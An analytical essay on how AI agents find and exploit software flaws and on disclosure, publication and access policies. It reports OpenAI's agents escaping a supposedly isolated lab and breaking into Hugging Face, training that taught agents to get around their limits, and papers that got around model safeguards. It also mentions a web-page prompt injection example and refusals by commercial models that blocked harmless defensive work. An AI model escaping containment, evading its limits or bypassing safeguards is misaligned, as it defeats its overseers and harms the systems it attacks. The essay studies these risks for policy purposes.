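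On November 19th Carlini wrote that he expected language models to be able to find and exploit zero-days "soon", and that this would "not be a fun world to live in". Google's Big Sleep had already found a real flaw a year earlier, so the new part was exploiting them. He also thought it plausible that progress would stall. He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and would gain financially if language models succeeded, and asked readers to keep that in mind. In April 2026 he was the first-named author of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, which reported the ability he had expected. His forecast came true within five months and deserves some credit, even though his employer built the model and ran most of the tests.

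Thomas Ptacek's essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) put the price of an expert's attention close to zero, but the evidence is mixed. Heelan's exploits for a small JavaScript engine were nearly that cheap, but Anthropic's for Windows cost far more, and somebody still has to check what the agents report.

*Shiny, Sharp Objects* (2026), a sharply sceptical essay by a professional defender of computer systems, came out on July 27th, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It complained that OpenAI had presented no evidence for its story. Some people suspected the company of staging the affair to advertise its next model. The essay considered it more likely that OpenAI's "highly isolated" laboratory wasn't isolated, and called this extreme negligence. It argued that no program, however clever, could have got out if the laboratory had been properly separated,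 both physically and logically.

OpenAI's technical report in August supported part of this, because the agents had escaped through a service they were supposed to use. But weak isolation explains only how they reached the internet, not how they then moved so quickly through Hugging Face's systems. The evidence now suggests both that the company was negligent in isolating the agents and that the agents were very capable.

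The writer also complains that AI companies show off attacks and neglect defence. The writer grants that finding the OpenBSD flaws with Mythos Preview was impressive, but points out that even those flaws belong to known patterns. The writer takes the companies' silence about stopping live attacks as an admission that the models can't do it, but silence is weak evidence for that. Mozilla's repair of 271 flaws is also a large defensive success, though it happened before any attack. The complaint is stronger for networks under attack, where there are few published results.

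Hugging Face presented its investigation as a success for defensive AI. Agents went through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. *Shiny, Sharp Objects* says this amounted to a single prompt asking a model to analyse the data, and considers it a good way to recover after a defeat. The investigators had first tried Claude Code, which refused because of its safeguards, so they turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. A badly placed line can thus keep the victim of a break-in from getting help from a commercial model. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with Fable 5.1, whose filters will block some harmless work because the company chose a wide safety margin.

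The writer accepts that the danger is real, and ends the essay by calling the models "obviously dangerous in their present state" and comparing the rules for them unfavourably with the legal and technical controls on society's most dangerous weapons. The writer also mentions benefits for defenders, such as sorting alerts faster and analysing malicious programs in minutes rather than hours.

Other practitioners have doubted the line's importance more than the abilities themselves. Heath Renfrow's remark that victims lose as much either way and Pesoli and colleagues' point about cheap stolen passwords could both be true even if Astra can do everything OpenAI reports.

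### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. OpenAI, for example, was more impressed than Irregular by what Astra could do against hardened targets. A test on the same targets, with the same defences, budget and expert help, would show how far the two accounts differ. OpenAI could make this easier by defining "hardened", since its Critical level depends on that word. Whether agents matched elite hackers in October 2025 was also a factual question, and tests over the following months mostly indicated that they did not.

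One person may draw the line at a new kind of attack, and another at a large increase in old ones. They disagree about which harms matter enough to change what people do, so more test results won't settle the argument. Both can accept everything in the NCSC's statement, but the first will conclude that agents haven't crossed the line, and the second that they crossed it in September.

Where to draw the line should depend on who is deciding. A company that may release a model to millions of people has reason to worry about the limits of the model's abilities, because one very capable user could cause a disaster. A hospital's security staff should care more about the volume of ordinary attacks. A researcher with a new browser exploit needs a narrower line than either, based on whether a model available to attackers could rebuild the exploit from the published description and how much that would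 cost.

Open-weight models are a better guide on that question than OpenAI's rating of Astra, because most attackers can't use Astra with its safeguards off. In ExploitGym the open-weight GLM-5.1 exploited hardly any of the flaws, and none with standard defences on. Those results are from May, and open-weight models have improved since, so the researcher should run the test again with the actual description and a current model. They should also follow Carlini's advice and write down beforehand what result would make them leave out the details. Otherwise, someone who has spent half a year on an exploit will be tempted to dismiss the agent's success as a fluke.

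## Disclosing flaws when agents can exploit them quickly

Leaving the details out of a paper protects users only until attackers work them out. Coordinated disclosure also depends on attackers being slow, at two points. Suppose somebody privately tells the booking firm about its flaw, and the firm needs three weeks to write a fix. The flaw has to stay secret for those three weeks. Once the firm releases the fix, anybody can locate the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one, so the five hundred clinics have to install the fix before an attacker exploits the flaw.

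Attackers used to need luck to find a reported flaw themselves before the software firm released a fix. Once the fix was out, they needed skill to work out the flaw from it before users installed it. Agents reduce the need for both luck and skill. They can also help the firm write the fix, but they do little to get a busy clinic to install it.

### A hint and ten minutes

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in the summer of 2026 that agents had made the usual open-source practice unworkable. Maintainers handle a serious flaw under an embargo, an agreed period of silence while they prepare the fix. But the corrected code often appears in a public repository before there is a finished release to install, and maintainers have normally counted on a week or two to finish the release. Willison (2026) summarises a case in which Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes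 for a flaw about ten minutes after the patch became visible, evidently because someone's programs were monitoring the repository.

Madhavapeddy then told his own agents roughly what the flaw was about, and they found it. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that he could have been exploiting the flaw "well before the public patch was available".

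If an agent can find a flaw from a rough idea of it, an embargo can fail without anybody breaking it. A maintainer who asks administrators to prepare for an urgent update on Thursday gives a hint, and so does a developer who quietly rewrites an obscure part of the code. Such hints used to be of little use because following them up took days of reading. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster.

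The argument is persuasive, but its evidence is one incident. Probes alone don't show that anyone could break in, and an ordinary script that recognises a familiar kind of mistake could have sent them without a language model. Madhavapeddy knew the answer when he wrote the hint, so it may have been better than what a stranger would get from a rumour. A fair test would give agents the vague notices that maintainers actually post, covering many flaws, and include a few notices about code with no flaw. Even so, the choice of model matters. Attackers can run DeepSeek's model on their own machines, so Claude Fable's refusal would have delayed them only briefly.

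### From patch to exploit

Attackers were speeding up before agents could help them much. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, calculated that attackers took 63 days on average to exploit a patched flaw in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. Language models can't explain the fall, because they were mostly giving advice in 2023. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. But five days was already too short for a clinic that updates its software once a month.

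More recent evidence on agents comes from individual tests. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that a researcher named Anand compared the code of React, a widely used tool for building websites, before and after several security patches. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes. This used to take experienced people days.

Makers of commercial software get some protection from keeping their code private. Happe and colleagues point out that language models can turn a finished program back into something like its source code, which weakens that protection. Some of it remains, since Mythos Preview failed to exploit 13 of the 21 patched Windows flaws in Anthropic's test.

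Together these cases show that the patch window can now be as short as an afternoon for some flaws, but not how many. A count of the flaws that attackers exploited within a day of the patch, before and after spring 2026, would be much better evidence than individual cases.

The wait before the patch is also getting riskier. Linux developers often repair a flaw in public without explaining the change, and tell only a closed list of engineers how serious the flaw is. They hope nobody else will notice what the change is for, but an outsider who does can end the embargo at once. The Decoder reports that the embargo on one Linux flaw found with AI broke within hours.

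Two finders may also discover the same flaw independently. Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, a program that lets other systems share files with Windows machines. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) estimates that people report "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. The studies of 2005 and 2017 found rates of about 8% and 13% in software makers' records. His rough estimate for one program isn't comparable with those counts, but one would expect a rise if many finders now use the same few models. When ten honest researchers have found the same flaw, Anand asks how many others found it and kept quiet.

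(Bagnall adds that the invalid reports have so far all been invalid in their own ways. If that holds, a duplicate is a useful sign that a report is true.)

### More reports than people can handle

Maintainers could fix flaws faster if they had fewer invalid reports to read. The project behind curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, used to pay people who reported flaws. During 2025 the share of valid reports fell from about 15% to 5%, so its maintainers went from reading about seven reports for every real flaw to reading twenty. The project ended the payments in early 2026, and the quality of reports then rose. Ending the payments probably deterred people who were sending guesses, but models also got much better at finding real flaws in those months, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the change of policy.

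Better reports may not reduce a maintainer's work, because a true report needs a fix, a test and a release, whereas a maintainer can discard a false one after an hour. Mozilla made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, nearly twenty times its 2025 average of 21.5 a month. The flaws that Mythos Preview found probably account for much of the increase. Mozilla has paid staff and a browser that updates itself, so most of those fixes probably reached users quickly.

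Project Glasswing's figures for open-source software are less encouraging. By May 22nd, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but hadn't yet reported them. Maintainers had therefore patched only about 5.5% of these 1,357 flaws.

Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slower ones, and none that took much longer than six weeks could have been counted yet because the project was only a little older than that. The average should rise as slower patches are finished.

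Companies that scanned their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That count includes minor flaws, so it isn't comparable with the 75, but Anthropic's explanation for the difference is convincing. A company that finds a flaw in its own program can repair it the same day, without having to persuade anyone or keep an embargo. Much of the trouble with disclosure arises because one person finds the flaw and another has to repair it, which suggests that search agents are best given to whoever can change the code.

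Where that isn't possible, the finder can at least do more of the work. One contributor to the mailing-list discussion said that anybody who uses AI to find a flaw should also use it to write a possible patch. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, agreed, and described his projects' procedures as "bursting at the seams" (Stanley, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). But a day earlier he had suggested keeping language models away from any patch under embargo, partly because he worried about flaws leaking early. It is difficult to follow both pieces of advice, though running a model on the maintainer's own machine might avoid the problem.

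### The rules that companies follow

Most written disclosure rules are still based on the older, slower pace of exploitation. Project Zero, Google's security research team, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, so that users can install the fix first. For flaws its models find, Anthropic also allows 90 days for a fix, and about 45 days between the patch and publication of the details. OpenAI's June 2025 policy sets no fixed deadline by default. OpenAI said then that it expected AI to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which would take longer to resolve.

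Fixed deadlines put pressure on makers who would rather not fix their flaws, and Schneier originally wanted disclosure for that reason. An open-ended rule gives more time to a volunteer who is doing their best, but it also lets a company stall.

The delays of 30 and 45 days after a patch are based on the assumption that attackers need the write-up. That was never quite true of experts, and Anand's half-hour with React suggests that, for some flaws, it is no longer true of non-experts either. The delay still protects users against attackers whose models can't rebuild the exploit. The number of such attackers depends on the flaw, so a single delay for all flaws looks increasingly arbitrary.

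In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing which maker and product a flaw affects within a week of reporting it, without giving technical details. The aim was to let other companies that build on the product prepare for a patch. This change looks riskier after Madhavapeddy's experiment. An attacker learns almost nothing from an announcement about a product as large as Windows, but one about a small library with ten thousand lines of code gives an agent a target it can search overnight.

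### Shorter deadlines, longer deadlines, fewer details

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argues against embargoes for many flaws. He thinks maintainers should assume that a flaw found with a publicly available model is already public. Several groups had reported the same flaw while it was under embargo, and one criminal with a similar model would be enough to start attacks. If secrecy slows the repair, he would refuse an embargo and fix the flaw in the open. Stanley was "sorely tempted" by the same idea.

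A shorter wait helps more when an attacker is more likely to rediscover the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 1% each day. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw is then about 60% over 90 days and 13% over 14 days. If the daily chance is a hundredth of that, the totals fall to 0.9% and 0.14%, and the extra time for a careful repair is probably worth the risk. Bachmeyer's rule makes sense for flaws that a public model finds easily, but much less sense for one that took a restricted model a thousand runs to find.

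Bagnall gives the main counterargument, that models also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. A public fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so they no longer have to find it themselves. Many distributors ship their own copies of programs such as Samba, so if one releases the fix on Monday and the others on Friday, the others' users are exposed for four days. Agents therefore make both rediscovery and late patching more dangerous, and these two effects push the break-even calculation in opposite directions. Bagnall's point supports releasing fixes together more than it supports long embargoes. A project could reasonably set a two-week embargo that ends with everyone releasing the fix on the same morning.

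The main argument for longer deadlines is the maintainers' workload. Ninety days is plenty of time to fix one flaw but may be far too little for forty, and a hurried patch can break things or leave part of the flaw unfixed. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. But extending every deadline to allow time for trivial flaws would also give attackers more time to exploit serious ones. It seems better for finders to report the worst flaws first and hold the rest back, as long as they keep track of them. If the 90 days start when the maintainer is told of a flaw, as they normally do, the 827 flaws in Anthropic's queue had no deadline.

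Finders can also publish less detail. Users need to know which versions are affected and how urgent the update is. Most don't need a working exploit, but people who test defences do, and other programmers learn more from a full explanation than from a warning. Withholding the exploit is a sensible default for the first few weeks, but relying on it for long would be a mistake because the patch reveals much of the same information.

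### A weakness that no patch removes

All these proposals depend on somebody being able to write a fix. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses that nobody can write a fix for. They affect RSA with 1,024-bit keys, an old form of the encryption method. No company owns RSA, and anyone still using such keys has to replace them, sometimes along with the device that stores them.

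DeepMind worked with cryptographers from the University of California, San Diego and the French institute Inria, and published two papers openly on its own site. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes both. The first concerns forging a digital signature, the code that shows a message or program came from the holder of a key. Another group had forged one in September, using 1,380 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) over five months. DeepMind's two agents repeated the forgery on the same key in under four days, using 391 core-years. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and corrected their own errors.

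The cost of a forgery fell from about $240,000 to about $70,000, assuming a core costs two cents an hour. But an attacker would first need the signing device to answer some four billion requests. The September group had attacked a real security device, while DeepMind used a software imitation and a test problem it knew in advance. Most of the saving came from better code and organisation, and the work involved no new way of breaking RSA.

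The second paper concerns factoring, which recovers the secret key itself. Breaking one 1,024-bit key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years, or roughly $90 million to $175 million at the same price for computing. The paper proposes a shared preparation that costs about as much as breaking one key and makes each key after that about 30 times cheaper to break. Breaking a hundred keys would then cost about as much as breaking four does now. Nobody has built this, and the estimated saving comes from a mathematical model. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits and longer remain secure.

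A 90-day deadline would have achieved very little here. There was no single maker to tell. Owners had already kept their 1,024-bit keys for years after the American standards body NIST stopped allowing new signatures with them, so they were unlikely to replace them within three months. A longer deadline would have had the same problem. Publishing at least gives those owners a reason to switch to longer keys, which have been available for decades. By the test that Carlini's cases suggest, DeepMind was right to publish.

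It is less obvious that DeepMind had to publish everything. For the owner of an old key, knowing what an attack now costs matters more than knowing how it works. The usual defence of publishing the method would be that it is only theory until somebody writes the program, which few people could do. Agents weaken that defence, since DeepMind's own agents produced a large and difficult program in days. The old keys are still protected by the computing bill and, for forgeries, by the need for four billion requests. Publishing everything therefore probably did little harm in this case, though it would have done more if the weakness had been easy to exploit.

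### Proving a weakness without showing it

In March 2026 another part of Google had made nearly the opposite choice. Its quantum-computing researchers had found a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies. It would need fewer than 500,000 qubits, the machine's basic units, compared with earlier estimates of about ten million. BeInCrypto reports that Google published these requirements but withheld the designs because they would show attackers how to carry out the attack.

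Readers would normally have to take such a claim on trust. Google instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check that somebody has a solution without seeing it, as sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) explains. The technique suits a weakness that will take years to repair, because it gives users a credible warning without giving attackers instructions. Rivals do learn from it that a better design exists, which is the kind of hint Madhavapeddy worries about, but finding a new quantum algorithm is much harder than finding a mistake in a web program.

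Google withheld an attack on cryptocurrencies even though nobody can run it yet, and published an attack on RSA that a rich attacker could run. This is probably because RSA users are more ready to switch. They have had a replacement for decades, while cryptocurrencies have no owner who can order an upgrade.

Disclosing a flaw is easiest when nobody uses the scheme yet. Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the weakness cut the work of attacking the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July, and the designers withdrew the scheme. A month's notice was enough because HAWK had no users to protect.

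### The warnings of December

Silence before publication can also do harm by letting rumors spread. In late November, a group of cryptographers put up a web page for a statement that it had not yet published. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that within days people were saying an AI company had broken RSA-2048, which secures much of the internet, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. Anthropic then released a theoretical result about lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods, and said it had no practical consequences for today's systems.

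On December 2nd three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The NSA's guidance lists methods to remove but includes no claim that anyone has broken them. The large technology companies backed the call to upgrade in a joint statement (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes the warnings to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice paper.

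In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new encryption methods quickly. This is sound advice, and people can follow it without knowing the details of the attack. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so every week of delay adds to what they will eventually be able to read. This is a strong reason to warn people early, even if the details have to wait. But if the warning doesn't identify the weaker systems, a bank with a thousand systems has to guess where to start.

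The government has since tried to limit the discoveries themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, relays reports that the Trump administration asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause this research and that all three did. One fear was that China might steal the results. A pause leaves less to steal and gives users some time to upgrade. But it doesn't bind anyone else, and others could still find the weaknesses these companies would have found.

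## Who should build, publish and use attacking agents

Three companies could pause their cryptography research because few others were able to do the same work. A pause on attacking agents would be much harder to arrange, because anyone who can connect a model to tools can build such an agent, and academics have been publishing theirs since 2023.

Suppose a university group builds an agent to break into booking programs, and the group then puts the agent's code online. The agent can attack any booking program, including ones nobody has written yet, so the group has no list of firms to warn and no patch to wait for. Rescorla uses P for the loss from public attacks. P falls as users install the fix for a published flaw, but it may rise when the agent itself is published.

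The risk of publishing an attacking agent may rise after release because users can replace the model inside it. Happe and Cito built a prototype called cochise, which attacks company networks. Happe and colleagues report that its success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that came out around November 2025. A success rate can only grow 25-fold if it starts at 4% or lower, so anyone who judged the risk of publishing cochise from its early results saw a tool that almost always failed.

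### Three kinds of indeterminacy

Happe and colleagues say agents are hard to control because of "indeterminacy" in their behaviour, impact and users.

The behaviour is indeterminate because the model's actions depend partly on chance, and the explanation it gives afterwards may not be the real reason for them. The impact is indeterminate because the agent has a general goal and many tools instead of one fixed target, and because outsiders can redirect it. For example, a website could contain text telling any agent that scans it to attack a different site. The users are indeterminate because people no longer need years of training or an expensive toolkit to break into systems, so nobody can predict who will use the agents or how much they will understand.

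Older tools had some of these properties. Besides fuzzers and Metasploit, Happe and colleagues mention scanners such as Nessus, which could have catastrophic effects on delicate equipment in a power plant. But few people can reach a plant's network, which compensates for the unpredictable impact. Happe and colleagues know of no earlier class of attack tool that was indeterminate in all three ways.

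Counterexamples are hard to find. Code Red's author lost control of where it spread, and other people could copy it, but its behaviour stayed the same. The programs that competed in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge come closer. They found, exploited and patched flaws without human help, and nobody could predict what they would find. But they needed powerful computers and worked on a simplified operating system that DARPA had made for the contest, which limited the damage they could do and the number of people who could use them.

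So the combination seems new for tools, but not for people. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how penetration testing works. A course is indeterminate in the same three ways, because the teacher doesn't fully know who will enrol, what they will attack later or how much damage they will do. Earlier writers on the ethics of such courses concluded that defenders need them, with codes of conduct and supervision. But anyone can copy an agent in minutes and run a thousand copies at once, whereas a graduate takes years to train and can go to prison for misusing the skills.

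The argument applies much more to releasing an agent than to building one. A group can restore the limit on impact by keeping its agent on isolated machines, and the limit on users by sharing it only with people it has checked. Happe and colleagues worry about losing both limits, which happens when somebody puts the agent online for everyone.

Happe and colleagues also discuss who is to blame if a researcher gives an agent the best safeguards available and somebody later connects a stronger model that gets around them. They think the researcher deserves little blame if nobody could reasonably have foreseen this. That was a fair excuse in 2023, but it is a poor one now that models improve so much within a few months.

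### What 54 papers reported

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito examined how researchers have handled these risks when publishing agents. In June 2026 they searched an index of academic papers and kept 35 of the 215 results. They then added 19 of the 186 works that cited two early papers in the field. Each of the 54 had to present a system in which a model chooses and carries out attacks, and to report results from running it. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits.

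Happe scored each paper on eleven points, and the two researchers discussed the difficult cases. They also had two language models score the papers using the same instructions and reviewed every disagreement.

Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) stated that the agent could help attackers as well as defenders. Only 8 (15%) reported a concrete mitigation, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI agents, but 49 (91%) described how the researchers kept the agent from damaging their laboratory or the immediate target.

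The code was public for 21 of the agents (39%), and another 6 papers printed the instructions that direct the model to attack. Four papers said the researchers had withheld the code for security reasons or restricted access to it, and the other 23 didn't mention release. Researchers who published code or instructions mentioned dual use more often (19 of 27) than those who published neither (12 of 27), so awareness of the danger evidently didn't lead them to keep the agent private.

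Nine papers mentioned that future models would change how well the agent worked, and most presented this as good news. Only two papers (4%) said that better models would also increase the potential for abuse.

Nine papers also described getting around a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the company that made the model. This is odd, because a way around safeguards is the only weakness in these papers that nearly always has a single maker to warn. Happe and Cito trace the practice to the field's two earliest papers, one of which is their own.

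The gap between 57% and 15% depends on what counts as a mitigation. If general advice about securing systems counts, the number of papers with a mitigation rises from 8 to 17. Counting it seems fair for many of these agents, since only one paper reported new vulnerabilities and the rest mostly automated familiar attacks, which ordinary precautions help against. Under Happe and Cito's most generous assumption, that every researcher who didn't release an agent withheld it out of caution, still only 38 papers (70%) have any countermeasure.

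The audit measures what researchers wrote, and some may have been more careful than their papers show. It also provides little evidence about exploit development, the ability that matters most in deciding whether researchers should publish attacks, because it excludes programs that only develop exploits.

### The conferences' rules

Most of these papers came out before the main security conferences tightened their ethics rules. All six conferences that Happe and Cito compared now reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply. In the table, "conditional" means a rule applies only in some cases or the conference merely encourages it.

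| Conference (2026) | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Not mentioned | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Not mentioned | Conditional |
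| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ACM AsiaCCS | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

USENIX Security has the strictest ethics rules. Authors must identify the people their work affects, weigh the harms, state why they decided to go ahead, and list their mitigations or the risks they leave unmitigated. AsiaCCS has only a sentence or two on ethics. Of the 54 papers, only 20 (37%) had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require.

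Happe and Cito expect many authors to satisfy the new rules by describing harms without preventing them. Researchers who test an agent on an isolated network with known flaws usually don't need an ethics board's review and have nothing to disclose. Even at USENIX Security, an author can meet the rule on mitigations by admitting that there are none. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly how authors will release an agent and how defenders can protect themselves against it.

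The rules should still do some good, because an author who has to write down why the benefits outweigh the harms may notice that they don't. But conferences have power only over people who submit papers, and the code may already be online before they submit.

Happe and Cito also suggest that authors explain how better models could change the risk, and consult an ethics board whenever an agent communicates over the public internet, even with a practice target. After last summer's break-ins, consulting a board seems like the minimum, though it may have looked fussy a year ago.

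### The argument that defenders must build them

Terry Yue Zhuo and three other computer scientists argue almost the opposite of restraint in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, from February 2026. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Defenders have relied on a shortage of skilled attackers, who can't afford a tailored attack on every target.
2. Agents end that shortage. They don't need to be experts, because an attacker can make a profit even if most attempts fail.
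3. Safeguards can't prevent this, because attackers can run open-weight models or train their own.
4. Attacks by agents are therefore inevitable.
5. Today's defensive tools look for flaws but are poor at predicting how attackers will use them at scale. An attacking agent can show this.
6. Defenders should therefore build the most capable attacking agents themselves, under control, before attackers do.

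Most of the paper's evidence supports the claim about safeguards. Developers can remove attack code from the training data, but a model can still work out an attack that the data never described. Trained refusals weaken when somebody retrains the model. Filters that check one request at a time can miss an attack made of harmless-looking steps. Controls on access stop working once the weights leak or another developer releases an equivalent model.

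Zhuo and colleagues make three proposals. They want regularly updated benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack. They want researchers to train agents for attack on cyber ranges, instead of guiding general models through fixed procedures. They also want strict rules for the trained agents. Developers would test each version and use its score to decide where it may run. Attacking agents would run only on audited ranges, and developers would use what the agents learned there to build defensive agents that could be released safely.

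Safeguards don't stop a skilled attacker with a private model, but they would be worth having even if they stopped only half of all attackers. Many attackers are neither skilled nor patient. Some of those the NCSC described in the autumn were paying for illicitly resold access to commercial models, so they presumably had a reason not to use a free one.

The case for training agents specifically to attack is also out of date. The paper gives 28.9% as the best score on CyberGym and treats agents trained to find zero-days as largely unexplored. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored nearly three times as high without any training specifically for security. Defenders can now get an attacking agent without building one, so training one specifically for attack would mostly extend what such agents can do.

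The plan to confine agents to cyber ranges looks weaker too. In July, OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in a sealed test environment, but they broke into Hugging Face. Zhuo and colleagues like ranges for training partly because success is easy to measure, but OpenAI found that rewarding that kind of success had taught its agents to get around their limits. Anyone training an agent this way would have to penalise it for leaving the range at least as reliably as they reward it for breaking into targets inside it.

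A purely defensive agent also requires developers to separate defence from attack. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026), a short post by a software developer, therefore goes too far in claiming that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as exploiting it. But Mythos Preview could do both, so developers may have to restrict what the agent does, and a user with the weights could remove those restrictions.

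Zhuo and colleagues give a good answer to the objection that criminals would avoid agents because they are unreliable. They argue that phishing kits and exploit tools were also unreliable at first, and criminals adopted them because they were cheap. The warnings from Britain and the FBI this autumn suggest that this argument was right.

### The argument for withholding them

Happe and colleagues start from the rule that a security tool should do no harm. If a tool helps attackers much more than defenders, they think its makers should withhold it, even though hackers traditionally publish everything. They expect agents to give attackers an advantage in the short term, because an agent produces attacks or reports in seconds, while defenders need hours to check a report and longer to fix the flaw.

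The usual reply is that free attacking agents would let small organisations test themselves. A penetration test is expensive, and most of the five hundred clinics have probably never had one. In the audit, 39 of the 54 papers mentioned the shortage of testers or the hope of making security available to more people, which made this the most common benefit.

Organisations get that benefit if they have somebody who can run the agent and repair what it finds. A clinic where the receptionist looks after the computers won't download an attack scaffold from a university website, but a criminal might. The firm that makes the clinic's booking program is better placed to use the agent, and it could get it privately. Nobody seems to have counted who downloads published agents, though such a count would be the best evidence on this question.

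The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhuo and colleagues also want to keep attacking agents away from the public, and Happe and colleagues accept that good defence requires research on attacks. They differ mainly on whether anyone should deliberately train stronger attackers.

Whether a researcher should publish a finished scaffold depends on how much it adds to the model. *Baselines Before Architecture* reports that a specialised scaffold added little beyond what GPT-5.5 achieved with a plain coding tool. Happe and colleagues recommend testing every agent with at least two models to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. If the scaffold adds almost nothing with a current model, publishing it does little harm and lets others check the results. If it adds a lot, the researcher can publish the results and share the code only with people who need it.

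Academics control less of the risk than they used to. When most of an agent's ability comes from the model, the company that built the model makes the important decision about release.

### Project Glasswing and the programme that followed

Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models but recommend that developers keep models with strong attack abilities closed and check their customers' identities. This is a version of "structured access", which Shevlane championed in 2022. Under structured access, people use a dangerous model through a service that its maker can monitor. The largest experiment with this approach began with Claude Mythos Preview.

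On April 7th Anthropic announced Project Glasswing with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it didn't plan to release the model to the public.

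The group grew slowly. Happe and colleagues note that the American government opposed an early plan to admit more companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations on June 2nd, after several weeks of working with that government and others. Ten days later, the export order ended everyone's access to the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that a set of American organisations regained access once the government approved.

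In October Anthropic moved from inviting organisations to taking applications. Its generally available models block most cyber work, but vetted users can now apply for weaker blocking at one of three levels (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
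|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, studying malicious programs, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, building attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

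Members of Glasswing move to Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for that level, and applicants must show that they are allowed to test systems such as power grids or payment networks.

An individual must provide an official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access has to run background checks on its staff, use devices it controls, and provide evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports. Anthropic normally keeps records of what users do, and it can withdraw access at its discretion. At every access level, it forbids certain uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

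By default, users may work only on their own organisation's systems or in bug bounty programs. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers give the model instructions directly.

These terms require secure log-ins and short-lived keys, which make it harder for a criminal to get around identity checks by stealing or buying an approved account. The terms can't ensure that an approved tester has the system owner's permission for each attack, so Anthropic still depends on its monitoring and the tester's word.

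### OpenAI's programme

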